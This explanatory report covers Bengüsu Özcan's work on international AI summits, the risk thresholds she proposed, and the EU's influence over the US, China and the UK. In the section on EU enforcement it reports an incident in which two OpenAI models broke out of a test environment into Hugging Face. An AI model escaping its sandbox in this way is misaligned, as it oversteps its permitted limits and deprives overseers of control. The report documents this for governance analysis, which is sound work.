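# Bengüsu Özcan on the EU's role in international AI governance and summits

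## Who is Bengüsu Özcan, and how did the AI summits change from Bletchley to Paris?

Bengüsu Özcan researches AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions through which governments try to steer artificial intelligence. She did most of her published work at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels that advises policymakers on fast-moving technologies. She focuses on "advanced AI", CFG's term for the most capable general-purpose systems and their likely successors. She mainly examines what governments should agree on at the international AI summits that began in England in 2023, and what the European Union can do about a technology built mostly by American and Chinese companies.

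### Her background and publications

Özcan studied industrial engineering and psychology at Sabancı University, then took a master's degree in quantitative methods in the social sciences at Columbia University, with a thesis on how users perceive recommendation algorithms. Before joining the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), she was a recruitment analyst at a high-performance computing startup whose mission was AI safety, and held jobs and internships in areas such as digital ad fraud and product management, according to CFG's staff page *Bengüsu Özcan*. She also spent a year in a futures-research network at the Copenhagen Institute for Future Studies, and has published several books in Turkish and a science-fiction novel in English. In Turkey she co-founded AI Safety Türkiye, which runs events, a blog and a newsletter. The group's *Our Team* page lists Berke Çelik as director, but its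 separate biography page, *Bengüsu Özcan*, gives Özcan that title, so one of the two is probably out of date.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) lists Özcan as an Advanced AI Researcher based in Istanbul. But CFG's board has decided to move its whole advanced AI portfolio into Arq, a new independent foundation under Max Reddel, according to *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*. Her frequent co-author Daan Juijn now directs research at Arq, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. CFG's announcement named only Reddel, so it is unconfirmed whether Özcan has moved too.

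Nearly all of Özcan's published work is co-written. She wrote two papers before the Paris summit of February 2025 with Eva Behrens, a colleague at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) who specialised in international AI policy. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares how industries such as nuclear energy and aviation manage risk. CFG's *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, the shorter paper, makes requests to governments based on that study. Özcan is the second author of both. The web version of the second paper, titled *AI risk thresholds*, has the same text as the PDF but credits only Özcan, while the PDF also names Behrens.

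The later works have longer author lists. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) sets out five scenarios for the technology's future. Özcan is listed first of four, ahead of Juijn, Jakob Graabak and Sam Bogerd, but the order is alphabetical by first name, so it is little guide to who did what. She is fifth of eleven on *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report that CFG and the research institute RAND Europe published in December 2025. The report defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. RAND held a webinar on the report in January 2026, and the recording, *Is Europe Prepared for AGI?* (Shamir, Negele and colleagues, 2026), lists her as one of four speakers.

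The Centre for Future Generations' (CFG) *AI Preparedness*, part of the same line of research, tests policy options for Europe against the five scenarios. CFG dated it to the start of April 2026 in *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, a grant report on the funding site Manifund. The recommendations in *AI Preparedness* are best read as CFG's rather than Özcan's. There is very little evidence of her opinions apart from those of her co-authors.

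### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the first summit, officially named the AI Safety Summit, for 1 and 2 November 2023. He deliberately kept its purpose narrow. He wanted governments to reach a shared view of the dangers of "frontier AI", the most capable models at the time, above all their misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons and the loss of human control over them. Sunak invited China despite objections from within his own party, and China sent a vice-minister. The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, the Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the heads of several AI companies also attended.

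Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. The summit's real diplomatic achievement was that both the United States and China signed. The signatories acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to keep meeting, but they took on no other obligations.

The companies offered slightly more. Several published their safety policies before the summit at Britain's request. On the second day, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft agreed with a smaller group of governments that states should help test new models before release. That group included the EU but not China. In her speech, von der Leyen called for independent scientific expertise, common testing standards and a system for reporting incidents and raising alarms.

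The Bletchley summit had two lasting results. The first was an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The second was the AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States each announced one that week.

Trade unions and civil society groups objected to the summit's narrow purpose. In a letter to Sunak with more than a hundred signatories, they called it a closed-door event that focused too much on speculative dangers and was too close to the companies that would profit from the rules. The French organisers of the Paris summit later went a long way towards answering these criticisms.

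South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its title, the AI Seoul Summit, no longer included the word "safety", which was now one of three aims alongside innovation and inclusivity. (Behrens and Özcan still called both meetings "AI Safety Summits" in their Paris paper.) Leaders met by video, and ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and a statement of intent on the science of AI safety. The statement became the founding text of a network of safety institutes.

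That network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members. The EU has no institute like the UK's, so it was represented by the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Council of the EU had approved the Act in the final legislative vote on the day the Seoul summit opened.

On paper, Seoul went further on safety than any summit before or since. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a second statement, which recognised their role in "identifying thresholds" above which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen developers, including France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu AI and the main American laboratories, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it would assess severe risks, when it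 would consider them intolerable, and what it would do as a model approached that threshold. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below its own threshold.

These promises were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. But the promises had a deadline, the next summit, and the governments had also said they would work on thresholds before then.

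### Paris

France held that summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and named it the AI Action Summit. Anne Bouverot, the French special envoy for AI, said the aim was to "move to concrete actions" rather than collect more voluntary commitments. Behrens and Özcan reasoned that if governments wanted action, the natural first step was to agree on international risk thresholds, since the same governments had accepted the need for them nine months earlier.

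The French hosts meant something else by the word. They organised the summit around five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Catastrophic risk, which had been the whole subject of Bletchley, became one part of the trust theme. More than a thousand people from over a hundred countries attended.

Investment got most of the attention in Paris. On the eve of the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, mostly private and largely for data centres, with big shares from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian fund manager Brookfield. Von der Leyen followed with a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU, of which companies and investors had offered €150 billion. Both figures were pledges and targets rather than money spent. In the same week, the Commission dropped its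 draft AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to win compensation. The EU had come to Bletchley as the author of the world's most ambitious AI law, but in Paris its leaders mainly wanted to show that Europe welcomed investment.

The summit also appears this way in Özcan's later work. In the first of the five scenarios they published that July, Özcan and colleagues mention the Paris summit only as the point after which Europe "stepped up its AI investments".

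JD Vance, the new American vice-president, gave the speech that people remember, telling delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, complained that EU digital law burdened American firms, and cautioned governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes.

About sixty countries and international bodies, including China, India and the EU, then signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It covers access for poorer countries, labour markets, market concentration and energy use, and lists safety among desirable qualities. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

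The two governments had different reasons for refusing to sign, though news reports tended to treat the refusals as a single snub. Washington gave no formal explanation, but Vance's speech leaves little doubt that the administration disliked the whole idea of international rules for AI. The British government said that it agreed with much of the text, but that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with the harder questions of national security. Britain did sign separate texts in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, which makes its explanation easier to believe, though some critics at home suspected that London simply did not want to cross Washington.

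Bengio thought the Paris summit was a retreat from safety, and called it a missed chance to take seriously the risks that his panel's report had documented only days before. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called it a missed opportunity and wanted more attention to security risks and to the speed of progress. Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, each defended the summit in their own way for broadening an agenda that had been too narrow from the start. On this view, AI policy should not belong to a few rich countries worried about hypothetical disasters, and most of the world wants to know who will have access to AI and what it will do to jobs.

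As its defenders point out, Paris drew far more countries than Bletchley and took up concerns that critics in 2023 had accused Sunak of ignoring. But the hosts could have widened the agenda without dropping the old one, on which the summit's record is poor. The governments' work on thresholds was due in Paris, yet the Paris statement contains nothing on it. The deadline for companies to publish their safety frameworks had some effect, as several did so in the days around the summit. Others, including Mistral AI, missed it, and no government made an issue of it. Developers made no new set of safety promises to follow the one from Seoul.

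The vocabulary also changed outside the summits. Within days of Paris, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025, the United States turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies kept testing models, so much of the technical work continued under the new names.

### New Delhi and the United Nations

India hosted the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first in a developing country and by far the largest, and its agenda was development, access and adoption. According to the Indian government, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the closing declaration. The United States and Britain signed this time, as did China and the EU. The declaration cannot require much of its signatories, since the United States signed it even though the head of its delegation,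 Michael Kratsios, used the summit to reject global governance of AI outright. Companies again made voluntary commitments, but these covered sharing data about how people use AI and testing models in more languages, whereas in Seoul companies had promised to hold back a dangerous model.

One side session dealt with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that helps developers comply with the AI Act. According to Digital Watch's *How the EU's GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance*, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the Act, told the session that many companies already complied with the parts on risk mitigation, but he worried about whether the AI Office had the resources to match them.

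In one of the more pessimistic endings in their 2025 study, Özcan and colleagues imagined a summit later in the decade that drew mostly Western nations, dashing hopes of wider cooperation. So far, attendance has instead grown, with Paris and New Delhi drawing far more governments than Bletchley and Seoul, but those governments agreed on less about the most dangerous systems. The EU has signed the main text of all four summits, which none of the United States, Britain and China has done. This shows consistency, though signing now requires little of a government.

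The summits now exist alongside a UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The UN General Assembly voted in August 2025 to set it up, along with a scientific panel of forty experts. Every UN member has a seat in the Dialogue, which no summit host has offered. But the Dialogue cannot make rules, and its remit excludes military AI. The EU is only an observer in the General Assembly, so it exercises influence there through its member states. One of them, Spain, led the negotiations on the founding resolution with Costa Rica. The summit series is due to continue in Geneva in 2027, with Switzerland as host.

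## What did she want governments to agree at the Paris summit?

Behrens and Özcan wanted governments to agree in Paris that the world needs common risk thresholds for advanced AI. A risk threshold is a level of risk above which nobody may develop or release a system without further safeguards. They accepted that nobody could yet write a precise threshold, so their Centre for Future Generations paper for the summit asked governments to adopt rough ones at once and refine them later. Governments would also need a shared vocabulary and national regulators to apply the thresholds.

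### Lessons from four older industries

Behrens and Özcan had already compared AI with civil nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. They chose these industries because their failures, like those of advanced AI, can do large, irreversible harm that is hard to predict and can cross borders. They examined three jurisdictions for each industry, and conceded that none of the four resembles AI in every important respect. Because they also chose industries with mature systems for managing risk, they could describe what those systems have in common, but not which of the common features make the industries safe.

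In all four industries, public authorities decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must prove they stay within it. The American nuclear regulator, for example, wants operators to show that the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000. American aviation rules set a target of less than one critical system failure per billion flight hours. Other regulators rely less on numbers. Britain's nuclear regulator asks operators to reduce risk as far as is technically and economically feasible, and medicines agencies weigh a drug's side effects against its benefits. But within any one country, all companies of the same type face the same rules, and inspectors keep checking after a plant opens or a product goes on sale.

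Behrens and Özcan found an "inversion" of this arrangement in AI, where the companies decide what risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and government institutes can test a model only if its developer lets them. By late October 2024, five companies had published a safety framework or something like it, three had only answered questions from the Bletchley summit, and nine had published nothing comparable.

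The frameworks also differed from one another. Anthropic promised to halt both development and release of any model that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. At its nearest equivalent level, OpenAI promised only to halt release, so it could have kept developing the model internally, where someone might still have stolen it. Outside checks were weak too. When OpenAI assessed its o1 model, one of the external testers did not have enough time to finish.

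They cite the banks before the 2008 financial crisis as evidence that self-regulation can fail, and the two Boeing crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed more than 300 people, as evidence that rules need real oversight. The Boeing case complicates their argument because aviation is one of the industries they use as a model. Aviation had thresholds, licences and inspectors, but Boeing still withheld critical information about a flight-control feature from the regulator. AI companies know far more about their models than any government does, so an AI regulator would face the same problem.

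### The four recommendations

Behrens and Özcan first made a modest request, that governments agree they need international thresholds and that each promise to help develop them after the summit. The safety institutes and the companies would share research, and an organisation such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, might chair the work.

The Seoul promise gave them some reason to expect this much, though it was weaker than the UK government's announcement suggested. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said "we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". But in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity* (2024), ministers expressed only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

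The paper's second recommendation was to adopt interim thresholds based on capabilities and computing power. Behrens and Özcan proposed three capability thresholds, which are abilities that signal danger in an AI system: helping with biological synthesis, replicating itself, and altering and improving its own code. They also wanted a compute threshold, a limit on training computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Later summits would revise the thresholds, and a permanent body might eventually take over that work, perhaps one that grew out of the network of safety institutes.

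Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit had already named help with biological weapons and autonomous replication as capabilities that could pose severe risks, so self-improvement was the only item on the list that clearly went beyond what they had signed. Behrens and Özcan did not explain whether a model would have to both exceed the compute limit and show a dangerous capability, or whether either would be enough. They also did not specify what a developer would then have to do, which could range from further testing to a complete halt.

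Their third recommendation was that governments agree on definitions of terms such as "frontier AI", "alignment" and "control". A working group, similar to the one behind the international scientific report, would draft them. Their own paper illustrates the need, because it uses "risk threshold" differently from Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), whose *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* defines the term by the probability and severity of harm. By that definition, the interim "risk thresholds" in the Paris paper are capability and compute thresholds, since neither measures how likely harm is.

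Finally, each country would create a national AI regulator by the end of 2025. The model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which outlines what nuclear regulators a country should have and what they should do, such as granting licences and inspecting plants. Each country then decides how to organise them.

The nuclear precedent supports a weaker conclusion than Behrens and Özcan drew from it for Paris. They wrote that nuclear power and the other three industries define risk thresholds internationally. But in their longer study, they had found that the IAEA leaves the detailed thresholds to national authorities, and that France's limit for reactor failure is ten times stricter than America's. What countries share is mostly a view of which risks matter and what a regulator should do about them. Governments at a summit could more easily agree on that than on common thresholds,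 though AI companies would then face different limits in different countries.

Behrens and Özcan proposed reducing that burden through adequacy decisions. The EU already uses these in data protection, where the Commission can declare another country's privacy law good enough for personal data to flow there freely. Under the Centre for Future Generations proposal, a government would recognise another country's AI law as adequate. A model that the other country had declared low-risk could then enter the government's own market without further procedures. If the EU recognised South Korea's law, a Korean developer whose model had been declared low-risk at home could release it in France without a second review.

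This would give companies a reason to want regulation at home. Without comparable standards, though, developers could seek clearance in the most lenient country that others recognised, which is the best argument for agreeing on thresholds first.

### One model under two laws

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of a model trained with 3×10²⁵ FLOP, for example, would have to notify the Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

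In the United States, President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 generally set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers of models above it had to report their training plans and safety test results to the federal government. The example model used less than a third of that amount, so its developer would have had nothing to report under the general rule, even though the model counted as a systemic risk under EU rules.

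A shared threshold would have removed the mismatch, but its effect would have depended on the number chosen. A threshold of 10²⁵ would have required the United States to cover the model as well, while 10²⁶ would have required the EU to stop treating it as a systemic risk on the basis of compute, which could have weakened European law. The Centre for Future Generations paper mentions both figures as precedents and leaves the choice open. The capability thresholds matter more for a model of this size. If a dangerous capability were enough by itself to require extra safeguards, a model that could help to make a pathogen would need them wherever governments set the compute limit.

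President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit, which left the federal government with no compute threshold to align with Europe's. The paper treats the order as still in force. California put the same 10²⁶ threshold into a state law in September 2025, and the example model would fall below that too.

### Was the science ready?

Aviation regulators can ask for a failure rate of one in a billion because engineers have long records of how aircraft parts behave. During the Paris summit, Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought nuclear and aviation specialists together with AI companies and the EU AI Office to discuss whether AI could have similar limits. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the session on the OECD's AI website, some participants doubted it because frontier systems are new and keep changing,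 there are few past incidents to learn from, and a general-purpose system can cause harm in too many ways to estimate easily. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds.

Behrens and Özcan had anticipated the objection. They argued that imperfect thresholds would protect the public better than none, and that regulators in radiology and food safety often rely on expert consensus where experimental data are scarce. This is a good defence of acting before the evidence is complete, but it is less helpful on how to act. Radiation experts could at least measure a dose and infer the likely effects of small doses from the known effects of large ones, whereas there is no agreed unit for measuring the danger of AI.

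Self-improvement is probably the hardest of the three capabilities to define. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about red lines for autonomous AI research, meaning limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. The researchers were divided on red lines, and even supporters saw a problem with defining them. One supporter said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying danger. A developer can measure a benchmark score exactly, but the score may be a poor indicator of whether a model could speed up its own development. This is a reason not to set a numerical threshold early, though it also supports the plan to revise thresholds regularly.

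Compute, by contrast, is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less of it. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in September and October 2024 and found wide agreement that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. In a public consultation with 45 participants, 25 called compute an imperfect proxy. Behrens and Özcan reduced this problem by pairing compute with capabilities. A compute limit is easier to defend as a way to decide which models need closer scrutiny. Even for that use, survey respondents from companies leaned slightly against it, while those from outside the private sector tended to favour it.

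Behrens and Özcan acknowledge that any threshold also involves a value judgement. Only a complete ban would reduce the risk from advanced AI to zero, and it would remove the benefits as well. British officials, for example, once based a benchmark for nuclear power on the risks people accept in everyday life, such as traffic accidents. Behrens and Özcan wanted governments to consult the people AI would affect when making such choices about it.

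The survey partly supports Behrens and Özcan. On a scale from −2 to 2, Schuett and colleagues recorded an average of −1.43 for letting companies alone set thresholds, and −0.42 for leaving it to governments alone. Most experts evidently disliked the inversion that Behrens and Özcan complained of, but they wanted several groups to share the decision. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they warn that their questions may have implied that they were. The survey came out in August 2025, but the experts answered before the Paris summit, so it can't show whether events there changed their minds.

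### What Paris delivered, and what exists in 2026

Governments adopted none of the four recommendations in Paris. The closing statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) does not cover thresholds, common definitions or national regulators. Bouverot, the French envoy, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a sharply critical opinion piece.

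The Seoul promise lapsed without any government formally withdrawing it. Five months after Paris, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) still listed government thresholds as a key next step for the summits. In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reported that nobody had published an authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds.

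More companies have their own thresholds than when Behrens and Özcan did their comparison. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments by then had still not published a framework, and that none of the three Chinese signatories it lists had published one.

The published frameworks are still hard to compare. Jackson and colleagues found that Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks covers help to a "moderately skilled" attacker, while Microsoft's covers help to "low- to medium-skilled" attackers and Meta's depends on the harm that might result. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the danger but set no threshold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) makes a similar criticism of phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which identify a real concern but are too imprecise to enforce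 consistently.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to what Behrens and Özcan wanted. Its safety chapter applies to models that the AI Act classes as a systemic risk. Developers that sign it must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also define risk levels, largely by a model's capabilities, explain which levels they consider acceptable, and hold back any model that exceeds those levels.

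OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI signed the code, while Meta refused. The AI Act's duties are binding whether or not a company signs, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. Under the code, companies still write their own thresholds, but a public authority can check them. This only partly corrects the inversion, and only for models on the EU market.

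Governments have made less progress on shared terminology. The organisers of the thresholds session in Paris noted in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the different kinds of threshold had no universally accepted definitions. No summit has since set up the working group that Behrens and Özcan proposed.

No summit endorsed the deadline for national regulators before it passed at the end of 2025. The EU had the AI Office, but had created it before the paper came out. The British and American institutes cannot refuse a licence. Late in 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposed to assess countries partly on whether they have an official framework for rating AI risks, which suggests that many still do not. Adequacy decisions are even further off. Neither the EU nor the United States clears general-purpose models before release, so for now neither has a clearance that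 the other could recognise.

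## How much influence does Europe have over the United States, China and the United Kingdom?

The EU has influence over American AI companies because they want European customers and must follow EU law to serve them. It has far less influence over the American government, which in June 2026 stopped one company from serving Europeans at all. Europe can slow China's chipmaking but has little influence over Chinese models. Britain is the EU's closest partner in testing AI, but EU law does not apply there.

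Özcan addresses the question most fully in the December 2025 report on AGI that she wrote with ten others. Negele and colleagues concluded six months before the American order that Europe's main levers gave it only limited influence.

### How far behind is Europe?

Negele and colleagues compared Europe with its rivals on what developers need to build advanced AI. Their research ran to November 2025, but several figures are older.

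| | Europe | Rivals | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models | 6–12 months behind the frontier | China 3–6 months behind the US | 2025 |
| AI computing power | About 5% of the world total (EU) | US about 75%, China 14% | 2025 |
| Funding for AI start-ups | About 6% of the world total (EU) | Not given | First half of 2024 |
| Industrial electricity prices | 158% higher than in the US (EU) | Not given | 2023 |
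| Where top AI researchers work | 8% in continental Europe, 8% in the UK | More than half in the US, 12% in China | 2022 |

The computing figures are rough because they come from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers. Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026), which outlines a fictional scenario about the continent's decline, also puts Europe's share at 5 per cent, and puts the United States' at 80. The two works share authors, so this is hardly an independent check. The talent figures may be out of date, because three-quarters of the American scientists who responded to a 2025 *Nature* poll were thinking of moving abroad, though far fewer may actually go.

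Europe's plans would not close the gap in computing power. The EU wants up to five "gigafactories" with about 500,000 advanced chips between them, while OpenAI alone expected to have well over a million by the end of 2025.

### Chip machines and market access

Europe's strongest asset is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Almost every advanced AI chip depends on these machines, so a government that decides who can buy and maintain them has some control over who can build advanced AI.

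The Netherlands has used this power against China by blocking exports of EUV machines and later restricting some machines of the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) type. These controls significantly slowed Chinese chipmaking. But the Dutch acted under US pressure, so the episode is better evidence of US influence over the Netherlands than of European influence over China.

Europe would find it much harder to use ASML against the United States. The company relies on American technology, including that of its Cymer laser division, and American export rules can cover foreign products made with it. Europe also depends on the United States for defence, cloud computing and energy. Negele and colleagues describe an extreme case in which Europe delays equipment for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, but they stress that they do not recommend it.

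Tighter controls on China could lead it to retaliate economically and speed up its efforts to build its own machines. National governments are mainly responsible for export licences, so the EU cannot act without the Dutch government.

The other asset is the single market, with about 440 million consumers and 17 per cent of world GDP. The EU has often set conditions for access to it. Switzerland, for example, had to accept free movement of people in return for partial access. A similar deal on AI might require American developers to guarantee Europeans access to their best models. The developers would have reason to bargain because training costs keep rising and they need foreign sales to recover them.

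However, Europe would have to be willing to go without the models. A European company that runs on an American model would suffer immediately if the EU shut the developer out, while the developer would lose only part of its revenue. The American government can also overrule the seller. The Biden administration drew up a rule, since revoked, that limited how many advanced chips 18 EU countries could buy, even though many of them were NATO allies.

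### How could an EU rule spread abroad?

Regulation may give Europe less confrontational influence through the Brussels effect, in which companies that want access to the EU market tend to adopt its rules outside the EU too.

Suppose the EU requires a developer to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks. The developer decides that European sales justify the cost of testing. Because training a separate model for Europe would be expensive, it tests the one model it sells everywhere, so customers in Brazil or Japan also benefit. Other governments may then write similar duties into their own laws, partly because companies that already comply have less reason to object.

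Europe's influence can fail at every stage. A developer may launch late in Europe, not launch there at all, or comply only there. A developer cannot easily limit safety testing to one region, but it can switch off a label or a privacy setting outside the EU. Negele and colleagues expect more companies to do this if they come to see EU rules as unstable or fragmented.

Foreign governments may also copy the wording of a law without its substance, or choose a different standard. The text of China's 2021 data protection laws resembles the EU's, but Chinese authorities treat domestic AI companies more leniently than foreign ones. California preferred Biden's compute threshold to the EU's.

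Negele and colleagues think the Brussels effect is already visible in AI, since most leading developers have signed the EU's code of practice. But a signature shows only that a company intends to comply in Europe, not that it will do the same elsewhere. Many signatories had also promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, so it is hard to tell how much of their behaviour is due to the EU. Csernatoni, in *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, was more cautious in 2024, and expected parts of the AI Act to affect global markets without creating an international standard.

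### What can the EU enforce in December 2026?

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every provider must document its models. According to the Greek copyright body OPI, providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk have further duties on testing, security and incident reporting.

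Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

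The EU's simplification package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, days before these powers did. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content.

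The delay did not reduce the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The package gave the AI Office sole oversight of systems that a company builds on its own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The delay therefore weakened the EU's claim to have written a complete rulebook for AI more than it weakened the EU's power over the largest developers.

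The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

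An incident in July showed how much the EU still relies on what companies choose to tell it. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that Benifei, the MEP who helped negotiate the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

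### The United States

On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

European governments, companies and research institutions lost their access without notice, The Next Web (2026) reported. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. Five days after the order, Macron discussed access through "trusted partners" with G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

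The order may have been aimed more at Anthropic than at foreigners, as Fortune (2026) suggested. Trump had called Anthropic an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". Negele told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, that he saw both a wish to punish the company and a genuine worry that users could get around a model's safeguards.

The cut-off did not last for everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed in October that it had been testing Mythos 5 in July. But nothing in EU law could have prevented the order. The AI Act can require a company to make a model safer before selling it in Europe, but it cannot force the company to sell it there or the US government to allow the sale. Such an order also undermines the Brussels effect, because a developer that cannot serve Europeans has less reason to follow European rules.

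The United States also puts pressure on the EU's rules. Vance attacked them in Paris, and Negele and colleagues describe European governments hesitating over how to respond to American trade pressure. The EU has an Anti-Coercion Instrument for such disputes, but its members often cannot agree to use it because their economic interests differ.

Since the American midterm elections in November, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress, the Commission has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI. According to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises, von der Leyen sees an opportunity to work with Congress, though she expects it to take time. If the Commission makes progress now, it will be more because of the American election results than because of Europe's own influence.

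### China

China is ahead of Europe in AI and is also a possible supplier. Negele and colleagues reported in 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 scored 85.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while the most advanced model from France's Mistral scored 75.3 per cent. DeepSeek's model was also cheaper to use.

DeepSeek also publishes its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so a European company can run the model on its own servers and keep using it even if the Chinese government later restricts access. This protects access only to models already public. In July 2026, Negele told Jahangir that China had begun to restrict access to some open-source models.

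China has signed the main texts of three of the four summits, as many as the United States, but these texts contain no duties that the EU could enforce against Chinese developers. The AI Act applies to Chinese developers that offer models in the EU, though the threat of losing European customers is probably weaker for a company that earns most of its money elsewhere. Negele and colleagues name no Chinese companies among the signatories of the code of practice.

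### The United Kingdom

Britain has more capacity to test AI models than the EU, but less legal power over AI developers. Its AI Security Institute started with £100 million, and the government later pledged another £240 million. The institute can ignore many civil service limits on hiring and pay. The EU's AI Office started with €46 million, has less freedom over hiring and pay, and cannot work on defence or national security, which EU members keep for themselves.

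Negele and colleagues estimated that at least 300 people worked on AI policy and tracking AI progress across the institute and its parent ministry. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. The two numbers cover different kinds of work, so the real gap may be smaller. Even so, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

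The British institute depends on developers' cooperation, whereas the AI Office can now demand access to a model. The two would be stronger if they worked together, but developers might become less willing to let the institute test their models if it passed its findings to a regulator that can impose fines.

The EU has little direct influence over British policy. British companies must follow the AI Act when they sell in the EU, but Britain does not have to adopt similar rules at home. In June, Washington refused Britain an exemption despite the country's expertise.

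### Should Europe build, regulate or reduce its dependence?

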